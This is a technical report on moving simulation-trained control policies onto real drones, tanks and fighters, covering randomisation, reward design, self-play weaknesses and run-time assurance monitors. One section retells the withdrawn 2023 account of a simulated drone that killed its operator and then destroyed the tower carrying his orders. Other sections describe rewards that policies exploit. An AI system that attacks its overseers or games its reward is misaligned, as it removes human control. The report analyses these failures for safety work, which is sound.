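With the ±20% range, driving 0.1 m/s faster than 8.9 m/s would earn a tenth of a point, but the vehicle would slide about 4.5% of the time. Each slide would lose it almost 59 points, counting the points it would otherwise have earned. The best speed is therefore the highest that is safe on the most slippery ground in the range. If the real grip is 0.45, the policy trained without variation slides off and the other two get round. Training with the widest range reduces speed by 22%.

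Maximising an average does not protect against rare conditions, though. Suppose one training episode in a hundred has mud with a grip of 0.1, where the safe speed is 4.4 m/s, and the rest use the ±20% range. Driving at 8.9 m/s and sliding every time there is mud still averages about 8.3 points, while driving slowly enough for the mud earns only 4.4, so the policy will crash on mud even though it has trained on it. Adversarial training, another method that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, addresses this by training a second agent to apply the disturbances that most reduce the policy's performance. An evaluator should ask for results at the edges of the range as well as the average.

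Ferede and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and speed on real drones. They varied each measured parameter by up to 10, 20 or 30% either way, and also trained one general policy on ranges wide enough to include both drones. These are the results for the 5-inch drone:

| Range in training | Crash rate in simulation | Gates in 12 s, simulated | Gates in 12 s, flown |
|---|---|---|---|
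| None | 2.0% | 59 | 10 |
| ±10% | 1.5% | 58 | 46 |
| ±20% | 0.3% | 58 | 48 |
| ±30% | 0.1% | 48 | 42 |
| Both drones | 1.2% | 53 | 46 |

The crash rates come from 1,000 simulated runs, and the flown figures are averages of three flights. Adding just 10% variation in training was enough for the policy to fly the course instead of failing. That failure was hard to predict from simulation, where the policy that failed in reality crashed in only 2% of runs.

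The general policy flew both drones, although the 3-inch drone has about half as much thrust for its weight as the 5-inch one. Policies trained for one drone crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated runs on the other. On the 5-inch drone, the general policy passed more gates than the specialist with the ±30% range, but on the 3-inch drone it passed 31, fewer than the 35 to 39 passed by the specialists that worked.

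A policy's speed also depends on its reward. In their fastest real runs, Bahnam and colleagues' M19 policy took about 19 seconds and their M22 policy about 22. The two had identical randomisation ranges, 50% for most parameters, but M22 earned no extra reward for approaching a gate faster than 10 metres per second. So a developer who blames a slow policy on wide randomisation should be able to show that nothing else changed.

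The range of simulated delays has to reflect how delay works on the vehicle. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly a simulated quadrotor through aerobatics, varying drag by up to 50% either way and the drone's response to commands by up to 20%. The simulated drone responded to the average of the policy's commands over an 80-millisecond window that had ended 4 to 36 milliseconds earlier. The policy makes 100 decisions a second, so at the longest delay it had issued three more commands before the last one in the window took effect. With no further training, the real drone then flew repeatedly through a moving gate while upside down. Han and colleagues did not fly a policy trained without randomisation, so the flights don't show how much the randomisation helped. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the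 drone and the gates, which removed most of the perception gap.

Huang and colleagues did make this comparison, outdoors in a moderate breeze. On a figure-eight path, randomisation raised their drone's success rate from 30% to 60% at 1.6 metres per second, and from 20% to 50% at 2.5 metres per second. Those are large improvements, but the drone still failed about half the time on a path it had been given in advance.

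The ranges are guesses unless someone checks them against the vehicle. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that estimate the ranges from real recordings, or widen them automatically as the policy succeeds. A policy may also work somewhat outside its range. On the Delft drone's fastest lap, some of the measured forces and turning moments differed from the model by more than 30%, but the drone stayed stable. Still, given the failures when Ferede and colleagues swapped drones, nobody should rely on this margin without testing it.

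### Learning the simulator's errors

Sometimes no choice of parameters makes a simulator match, because its formulas leave something out. A residual model learns what remains. For the vehicle's motion, the corrected simulator computes

sₜ₊₁ = f_sim(sₜ, aₜ) + r(sₜ, aₜ)

where f_sim is the original simulator's prediction and r is a correction fitted to the differences between predicted and recorded movements. Other versions correct the command before it enters the simulator.

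The best-known example is Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, described by Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. They first trained a policy in an ordinary simulator, then flew it round the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They compared this record with the drone's own estimates to find the perception errors, and with the simulator's predictions to find the errors in the dynamics.

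The dynamics errors were largely repeatable, so the team corrected them by averaging the errors recorded in the most similar situations. The perception errors varied randomly even in similar situations, so the team modeled them with Gaussian processes, which predict a spread of possible errors as well as an average. They then continued training the policy in the corrected simulator.

The method needs little flying, but the measurements must be much more accurate than those from the drone's own sensors. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the errors depend on the drone and its sensors, the track and the surroundings. A correction learned in one hall may therefore be wrong in another. Where there are no recordings, the correction is a guess, and the policy can learn to exploit it during further training, just as it can exploit errors in an uncorrected simulator. Developers can guard against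 this by flying the retrained policy, recording again and checking whether the corrections still hold.

### Adapting from recent history

A policy that could measure the grip in the bend example would drive at the limit every time. Over the widest range, it would average 9.8 m/s instead of 7.7 without ever sliding. A vehicle can rarely measure properties like grip directly, but it can infer them from how it responds to commands.

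Rapid motor adaptation, a method Aljalbout and colleagues describe, trains this ability in two stages. In the simulator, where developers know every parameter, one network condenses the parameters into a short code that the policy receives as an extra input. A second network then learns to estimate the code from recent movements and commands, because the true values are unavailable on the real vehicle. On the vehicle, the second network keeps updating its estimate while all the weights stay fixed.

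The main weakness is that the policy can respond to a difference only after it affects the vehicle's movement. A vehicle may have to start sliding before the second network can detect mud. Different causes, such as a steady side wind and an off-centre load, can also produce similar movements. Tests should change the conditions partway through a run, because a policy that has adapted to one set of conditions may do badly in the first second of another.

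Adaptation does not always help. Ferede and colleagues gave their racing policy up to three of its past actions or states and saw no clear improvement in simulation. Giving it the simulator's true parameters did not clearly help either, which suggests that the difficulty was in learning to use the information rather than in estimating it. They suggest longer training or a different way of representing the parameters. Where a sensor exists, reading it is simpler. The small drone, for example, flew circles more accurately when its policy could read the battery voltage.

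### Fine-tuning on real data

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a policy that already works. Kaufmann and colleagues did this in their corrected simulator, so the real drone didn't have to crash for the policy to learn. Other developers update the policy's weights with experience from the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that combines a small amount of real experience with simulated experience, and penalises learning from simulated steps that don't match reality.

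Practising on a real vehicle is expensive and dangerous, and a tactical policy also needs an opponent for every encounter. Changing the weights creates a new policy, so results from before the update no longer fully apply. The same problem arises when developers change an agent between fighter flights. A policy can also improve on the practised task while losing an older skill, as the pursuing drone did in self-play. The obvious check is to rerun the old tests after every update.

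### Choosing what the policy commands

The size of the reality gap depends partly on the kind of command the policy gives. A quadrotor policy can set the thrust of each motor, total thrust and turn rates, or a higher-level command such as a velocity or position. The simulator has to reproduce the behaviour of any conventional software that carries out the command.

Huang and colleagues compared five interfaces in simulation. Commands for total thrust and turn rates gave the smallest hovering error and worked well in every task. Velocity commands did better at hitting targets and made route planning quicker to learn. Position commands limited the drone's agility because they passed through several layers of control. The researchers also reproduced the inner loop of PX4, a widely used autopilot, to keep the software the same in simulation and flight. When they fed both versions identical inputs,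 the outputs never differed by more than 0.00001. This rules out a mismatch in the code, though the motors can still respond differently.

Han and colleagues also chose thrust and turn rates, the commands human drone pilots use, as a compromise between agility and ease of transfer.

The Delft team instead let the policy set all four motors directly, 500 times a second. An inner-loop controller becomes unpredictable when motors approach their limits, as a racing drone's motors often do. Removing the controller also shortened the delay. But the simulator then needed separate values for how each motor turns the drone, and no other software smoothed the policy's commands. One early policy overheated the motors by switching them almost exclusively between minimum and maximum, so the team added a penalty for abrupt changes.

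Another advantage of higher-level commands is that they can mean the same thing on different vehicles. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) tested this in a simulator for air combat beyond visual range. Every 0.4 seconds, the policy requests a change in heading, altitude and speed and decides whether to fire. An inner-loop controller then works the control surfaces and throttle. Sun and Tan trained the policy only on a simulated F-16, froze it, and had it fly five aircraft against a fixed rule-based opponent. Each aircraft flew once with a controller tuned for it and once with the F-16's controller settings.

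| Simulated aircraft | Wins with its own controller settings | Wins with F-16 settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 (used in training) | 52.81% | 53.13% |
| F-15 | 47.40% | 24.90% |
| F/A-18 | 22.00% | 1.88% |
| F-22 | 80.11% | 0.00% |
| F-4N | 32.47% | 26.04% |
| Average of the four unseen aircraft | 45.50% | 13.21% |

The same frozen policy won 45.50% of encounters on unseen aircraft with the right controllers and 13.21% without them. The difference is clearest for the F-22, because a request for a turn is useless if the controller cannot make the aircraft turn properly. The small difference for the F-16 is due to chance, since both columns use the same settings for that aircraft.

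The average also reflects how good each simulated aircraft is. A simple rule-based pilot won 44.31% of its encounters in the F-22 but only 3.82% in the F-15. Excluding the F-22, the policy's average on unseen aircraft is 34% with the right controllers and 18% without them. Some differences remained even with a good controller. Training on all five aircraft raised the win rate from 22.00% to 33.54% on the F/A-18 and from 32.47% to 47.08% on the F-4N, probably because before that, the policy had learned what an F-16 can do and commanded the same from the other aircraft.

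These results cover transfer only between simulated aircraft models. Sun and Tan could recover only aggregate results from an older experiment, so nobody can check individual encounters or see how much the results vary between training runs. They report 960 encounters per cell, but no whole number of wins out of 960 gives the reported 22.00% win rate, so some cells may have a different number of encounters. The experiment supports the idea of a shared interface but does not estimate how well a policy would transfer between real fighters.

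For a tank or fighter that already has a well-tested inner loop, it makes sense to start with high-level commands and move to lower-level ones only if the policy needs more agility. Developers of small drones can start lower, since a crash breaks only a few parts. A high-level interface shifts part of the transfer problem to the controller, which engineers then have to tune and test for each vehicle.

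### Drone racing as physical evidence

Drone races provide some of the best public evidence that these methods work on real machines at their physical limits. In 2022, Kaufmann and colleagues raced Swift against three human champions, who had practised for a week on the 75-metre, seven-gate course. Swift controlled thrust and turn rates and used only its own camera and motion sensors during the races. It won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, and set the fastest time by half a second. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent's drone, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

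Swift's developers had recorded their corrections on the track where Swift raced. The race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 was a harder test of transfer. The organisers built the drones, chose the hall and the 11-gate track, and banned motion capture and precise measurement of the course. Each drone had a single forward-facing camera. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a US race with similar rules, identical drones, one camera and no GPS.

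The Delft drone won the time trial for AI teams and then the knockout tournament against human pilots. It reached 28 metres per second, or about 100 km/h. Another team in the championship, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), combined separate modules for perception, planning and control, and reached 43 km/h in the time trial. The two systems differed in too many ways for their results to show which interface is better.

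*An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the Delft drone beat three former world champions, but the heat results are incomplete. The drone finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and neither opponent has a recorded finishing time. The final has no recorded time for either side. Human pilots who finished other heats had times such as 19.14 and 20.74 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster when it finished.

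M17, the policy that won the time trial, completed only 5 of its 7 flights. M23, the slowest and most reliable policy, completed 88.4% of its 43 flights. In simulation, every policy succeeded about 90% of the time when all parameters varied by 30%. Simulated lap times predicted the real ones well, but simulated crash rates did not, because the simulator left out the errors the drone made when estimating its position from camera images.

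Both of M17's crashes happened because hard turns exceeded the accelerometer's range, causing false readings. The team fixed this by using the drone model's predicted acceleration whenever the sensor reading differed from it too much. M17 completed 2 of 4 flights before the fix and all 3 after it. On other flights, a camera cable picked up interference and corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The drone could complete the course with half its images corrupted, but it crashed in the flight with 75%. Varying drag and motor strength by 50% in training would not have prepared the policy for either fault.

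### From a known course to an open battlefield

The races show that a policy trained in simulation can control a real vehicle near its limits, using onboard sensors and computing, faster than highly skilled people can. For an evaluator, they settle the old doubt about whether such policies can transfer at all, but they provide much less evidence about tactics.

On a race track, gates mark the drone's route. The Delft policy received the positions of the next two gates, and the drone relied on the gates' rectangular shape to match its camera images to a map and work out its own position. Swift's perception system was designed for surroundings that look as they did during training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it can fail if the lighting changes. A vehicle in open country has no gates for correcting its position, and the landmarks on its map may have been destroyed.

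The human champions also differed from an enemy because they only set a time to beat, and neither AI system observed what they did. Swift took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind, while human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. Avoiding another vehicle is much easier than outmanoeuvring one that is trying to win, but in Abu Dhabi's race between four AI drones, the Delft drone flew into another team's drone while lapping it and came third.

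Randomisation has a related limit when the vehicle faces an enemy. A developer can measure how the wind and the ground vary and choose ranges to match, because neither responds to the policy. But an enemy who sees the vehicle fail on wet slopes can lead it onto more of them, so conditions that were rare in training become common.

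## Correcting goals and opponents that exist only in the simulator

Even if the simulator models the aircraft's physics accurately, a policy trained in it can behave badly in combat. Training adjusts the policy to score well under a reward that its developers wrote, against opponents that they supplied, and neither exists on a battlefield. If the reward left out something a commander cares about, such as getting the aircraft home, the policy is not trained to do it. The policy may also respond poorly to an enemy who fights differently from its training opponents.

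### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, before its ACE programme put them on real aircraft. Eight teams spent less than a year on their agents. Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, PhysicsAI and Aurora Flight Sciences finished in the top four, above SoarTech, Perspecta Labs, EpiSys Science and the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The teams ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

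Each fight took place between two F-16s in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), who built Lockheed Martin's entry, give the rules in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The simulator gave each agent the exact position, velocity and attitude of both aircraft, without sensor noise, and accepted stick, rudder and throttle commands 50 times a second. There was no gun. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of the line straight ahead of its nose. The damage per second depended on the distance d in feet:

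D = (3000 − d) / 2500

The rate was therefore 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet, a minimum altitude known as the hard deck. If neither aircraft had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

The final ran from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the last day, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16 to 4. Heron's agent, Falco, went on to fight an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and used replica controls. He never fired a shot, and Falco won all five fights.

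Heron's Falco usually turned straight towards its opponent, attacked from the front and veered away at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to accurate forward gun attacks, with quick kills as the two aircraft first met. In Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, Heron's lead developer credits smooth control. Falco changed its commands about 10 times a second, while many rivals seemed to change theirs 50 times a second and kept losing their aim for fractions of a second.

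Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, when he manoeuvred hard out of the plane of the turn and took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was a sensible tactic, because Heron's agents had hit the deck in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had focused on fixing this for the final, and Falco stayed above the deck and won.

### Which parts of the win could not carry over

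DeMay and colleagues conclude that the top agents could beat expert pilots, "albeit with some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information". Falco's aim depended heavily on that information. At 2,000 feet, one degree spans about 35 feet, so a 35-foot error in the opponent's estimated position could spoil the shot even if the aircraft flew perfectly.

Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about 0.000001 on different graphics processors. Over a simulated fight, these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places during training, but that does not help with the far larger errors of a real radar or camera.

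The simulated weapon also made the task easier. It did damage as soon as the aircraft's nose pointed at the opponent, so Heron did not have to teach Falco when to fire.

The head-on attacks are harder to judge. US training rules keep fighters at least 500 feet apart and forbid nearly head-on gun attacks, partly because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris. Falco had no such rules, and Banger said his training habits held him back. But Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said both aircraft routinely broke the limits, so habit may explain only part of the result.

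Attacking head-on was not simply cheating, because the training rules would not apply in a war. But collisions and debris would still matter, and the scoring that Pope and colleagues describe includes no penalty for either. A commander might accept the risk for a cheap uncrewed aircraft but not for a crewed one. Someone should make that decision deliberately, rather than let it result from a missing penalty.

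Some of the unrealistic conditions helped the human. Banger did not have to endure the g-forces of hard turns, and he could learn between fights while Falco could not, lasting longer in each successive round. Falco stayed within the F-16's g limits, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports, so it did not win by making turns that would break a real aircraft. Its precise control and basic manoeuvres could plausibly transfer, but its win rate could not. Javorsek suggested that the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020).

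### How a reward produces an unwanted tactic

Lockheed Martin's agent shows how a single term in the reward can change a policy's tactics. Pope and colleagues trained three policies for different parts of a fight, plus a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One of the three, called Control Zone, earned reward for pointing at the opponent from directly behind. In the two "shooter" policies, the developers replaced this term with

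r = −(θ / 180)^(4/9)

where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. The new term is best at θ = 0, wherever the opponent is heading. As a result, the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. They also had no penalty for getting too close. Control Zone did have one, but it applied only behind the opponent, where its purpose was to prevent overshooting.

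Published rewards often contain cruder errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined rewards that researchers had used to train self-driving cars. They could compare the scores that nine of these rewards give to a car that stays parked and to one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven gave the crashing car the higher score.

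Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward accepts. If G is the total reward for a trip, they looked for the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked score the same:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Under the reward, a policy should drive if its chance of success is greater than p. None of the nine rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver, based on a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash.

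The same calculation works for a dogfight. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for a win, 0 for breaking off and −c for a collision, and every attack ends in a win or a collision. Attacking then scores better on average than breaking off whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 / (1 + c). If c is 1, attacking scores better even when the chance of a collision is almost half. To lower that threshold to one in a thousand, c has to be 999.

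A penalty that large can stop a policy from learning. Early in training nearly every attempt goes wrong, so the policy may end up doing nothing. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

### The closing-speed correction on the X-62A

Shield AI, one of the companies whose agents flew the X-62A, describes early flight tests against a crewed F-16 in *Autonomy for the World*. Pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance to the target. Engineers built the limit into training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately in later tests. The company does not give the exact rule or any figures for the improvement.

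The flights also had fixed safety limits, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet between aircraft, and breaking one was grounds to stop the fight. These limits conflict with the AlphaDogfight scoring, which set the minimum altitude at 1,000 feet and awarded the most damage at a distance of 500 feet. An agent trained on that scoring would tend to fly towards positions that end a live test.

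A made-up rule shows the options for limiting closing speed. Suppose the agent must never close so fast that it would reach the 1,000-foot separation within five seconds:

v_max = (d − 1000) / 5

At 3,000 feet the agent may close at up to 400 feet per second, and at 1,500 feet at up to 100.

Developers can put this rule in the reward as a penalty that grows with every foot per second above the limit. Penalties are easy to train with because even small improvements raise the policy's reward. But the policy will still break the limit whenever doing so gains more points than the penalty takes away.

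A hard constraint in training removes this trade-off. The simulator can reject any command that would break the limit, or the training algorithm can search only for policies whose violations stay at or near zero. But training covers a limited set of situations, and if the constraint exists only in the simulator, nothing on the aircraft enforces it. Shield AI calls its closing-speed rule a constraint but does not explain how it was applied.

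Good behaviour learned in one setting may also fail in another. Pope and colleagues penalised flying near the hard deck, with a penalty that rose from almost nothing at 1,500 feet to 2 points at 1,300 and 4 at 1,000. All three of their specialised policies learned to avoid the deck, but the developers still had to include the penalty when training the fourth policy, because switching between the three could take the aircraft too low.

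Separate software on the vehicle can enforce a limit whatever the policy has learned, provided the software has accurate measurements and acts in time. But a policy that has never trained with the limit may reach it repeatedly, and each intervention will interrupt a manoeuvre. Penalties suit things a commander would be willing to trade off, such as fuel or smoothness. For a minimum altitude, it makes sense to enforce the limit outside the policy and also include it in the simulator, so that the policy learns to stay above it.

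### The 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

The best-known example of a reward error in a military drone comes from a simulation that was never run. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence sites. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it not to attack. After developers added a penalty for that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders. The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) was one of many reports that presented the simulation as real.

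Hamilton withdrew the claim, saying that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published his correction on 2 June, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. An Air Force spokesperson told reporters that the service had not run any such simulation, according to Task & Purpose. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* reports.

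The thought experiment illustrates a real difficulty, because a penalty for one harmful act leaves open other ways to reach the same result, but it is not evidence of how any existing system behaves. A policy could learn this behaviour by trial and error only if its simulator included an operator and a tower, let the drone destroy them, and gave it more points afterwards. The pursuit drones described earlier have no input that represents an operator.

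### Blind spots left by self-play

Even with a good reward, a policy learns to beat only the kinds of opponent it meets. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training falls short of this, and researchers measure the shortfall as exploitability:

exploitability(π) = max_ω u(ω, π) − v

Here u(ω, π) is opponent ω's average score against policy π, and v is the score the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a large game, but any opponent that averages more than v shows that the policy's exploitability is at least u(ω, π) − v.

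The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through self-play. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new policy solely to beat it. The attackers could see the network's output for any position, but not its weights.

Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead at possible moves. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hard-coded rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

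Another attacker, trained against the protected version of KataGo, found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 search steps per move, it lost 95.7% of games, though it needs far fewer steps to outplay the best humans. With ten million steps per move, it still lost 72%.

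The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but its trick is simple enough for a person to copy. A Go expert among the researchers learned it from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested several defences. One came from KataGo's developers, who had begun to start a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other, and built a new program with a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers, or retrained old ones, against each defended program.

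| Defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (Wang and colleagues) | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Training from attack positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training from attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker from the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

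The rows are not directly comparable because more search makes a program harder to beat. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. The defences also worked well against attacks the programs had already seen. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier attackers. But the ring trick worked again with slight variations that a human would find no harder to counter. One attacker learned an unrelated trick and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 steps. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it.

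These win rates do not predict how often a tactical policy would lose. An enemy would need something to practise against, such as a captured vehicle, stolen weights or a good imitation. When Wang and colleagues used their attacker unchanged against two other Go programs, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. Sensor noise and imprecise control might also spoil a trick that needs exact timing. But the tactical policies described earlier turn each observation directly into a command, so they are more like KataGo without search, which lost every game.

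Training against more varied opponents helps. Heron trained Falco against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Pope and colleagues used 30 opponents as well as self-play, and chose the difficult ones more often. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that league training in a fighting game generally made policies harder for trained attackers to exploit, but people could still beat the policies fairly consistently by staying defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

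An evaluator should ask the developers to train attackers against the exact policy that will go on the vehicle, and to report how much computing power they used. After each fix, the developers should train new attackers, because the old ones will probably fail even if the underlying weakness remains. Human pilots also need time to experiment, including with tactics that look foolish. Banger had five fights, totaling about ten minutes. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them.

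## Limiting what the policy can do on the vehicle

Training can make dangerous commands rare but cannot rule them out. Developers therefore put separate software between the policy and the inner-loop controller to change or replace commands before the vehicle carries them out. Engineers call this run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a monitor predicts whether a command from the policy would lead to danger. A backup controller, usually simple enough for engineers to verify, keeps a safe alternative ready. Decision logic then determines which command the vehicle receives.

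The monitor uses only the vehicle's state and the policy's output, so it works the same way however the policy is built. Developers can retrain the policy without verifying the monitor again, which helps when the policy changes between flights. Hobbs and colleagues still expect developers to have some confidence in the policy, and see run-time assurance as adding to it.

### Predicting whether the vehicle can still recover

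A vehicle can be within all its limits and still be certain to break one. The tutorial's example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The monitor therefore has to keep the vehicle inside a smaller region, the safe set, from which the backup controller can still prevent a violation. For a vehicle driving towards a ditch, the backup is to brake, and the vehicle is in the safe set if

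v² / (2a) ≤ d

where v is its speed, a is how quickly the brakes slow it, and d is the distance to the ditch.

The simplest decision rule is the simplex architecture. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives it as follows:

- If the policy's command would leave the vehicle in the safe set one time step later, pass it on unchanged.
- Otherwise, send the backup's command.

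Suppose a tank is 25 metres from the ditch and moving at 14 m/s, its brakes slow it by 4 m/s², and the monitor checks ten times a second. The tank needs 24.5 metres to stop, so it can still stop in time. The policy then commands the tank to hold its speed. A tenth of a second later, it would have 23.6 metres left and still need 24.5, so the monitor rejects the command and applies the brakes. After a tenth of a second of braking, the tank has 23.6 metres left but needs only 23.1, so it can still stop before the ditch.

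The rule depends on an accurate value for a. If wet clay reduces the braking to 3 m/s², the tank needs 32.7 metres to stop and ends up in the ditch, even though the monitor worked as designed. A monitor relies on a model of the vehicle, as a simulator does, and errors in the two models have similar causes.

Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance for a simple vehicle, but often not for a complicated one. In that case, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre on board, starting from where the policy's command would take the vehicle, and checks that the manoeuvre stays within the limits. The manoeuvre also has to end in a state the vehicle can maintain indefinitely. Ground vehicles and hovering drones can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, for instance in a circle. A longer backup manoeuvre allows the policy more freedom but makes the prediction more sensitive to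 noise and modelling errors.

### Switching, correcting and blending

A simplex switch replaces the policy's command entirely, so the vehicle may lurch. The switch can also chatter. The backup moves the vehicle back to safety, the policy regains control and repeats the same command, and the backup takes over again. This repeated switching can wear out actuators. One remedy is to latch the switch so that the backup keeps control until a condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or a person's approval.

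Another method looks for the smallest correction that keeps the vehicle safe. At every step, a program solves

u = arg min ‖u − u_policy‖²  subject to  dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here h is the margin to the edge of the safe set, and α is a function that is zero at the edge and grows with the margin. The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large and not at all when it is zero. In a simple case, a drone can change its vertical speed instantly, h is its height above a minimum altitude, and α(h) = 0.2h. The drone may descend at up to 200 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the minimum, but at only 20 when it is 100 feet above. If the policy commands a descent of 50 feet per second at the lower height, the program reduces it to 20 and leaves the rest of the command unchanged.

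The correction takes more computing than a switch. Sometimes no command satisfies every limit, so the vehicle still needs a backup. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, note that engineers usually choose α by hand, which can make the vehicle too cautious. The researchers instead train a network whose final layer can output only permitted commands, and have tested it in simulation. This avoids calculating a correction at every step, but an evaluator can no longer examine the safety mechanism separately from the network.

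Sources disagree about which method chatters. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and expect optimisation to remove it. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, attribute it to optimisation filters. They object to the simplex switch because it limits the policy to the region from which engineers have certified the backup can recover. They enlarge this region by providing several backup controllers and choosing between them according to the situation. Smoothness seems to depend on the implementation, so an evaluator should look at recordings of the commands that reached the vehicle.

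Blending averages the policy's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks.

| Method | What the vehicle receives near a limit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | The backup's command | Abrupt changes of control |
| Smallest correction | The permitted command closest to the policy's | Heavier computing, and sometimes no solution |
| Blending | A weighted average of the two commands | Intervenes well before the limit |

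### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Run-time assurance has been in service on fighters since 2014, overriding a human pilot instead of an AI policy. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre. If that path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground, the system rolls the F-16's wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot regains control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

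In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

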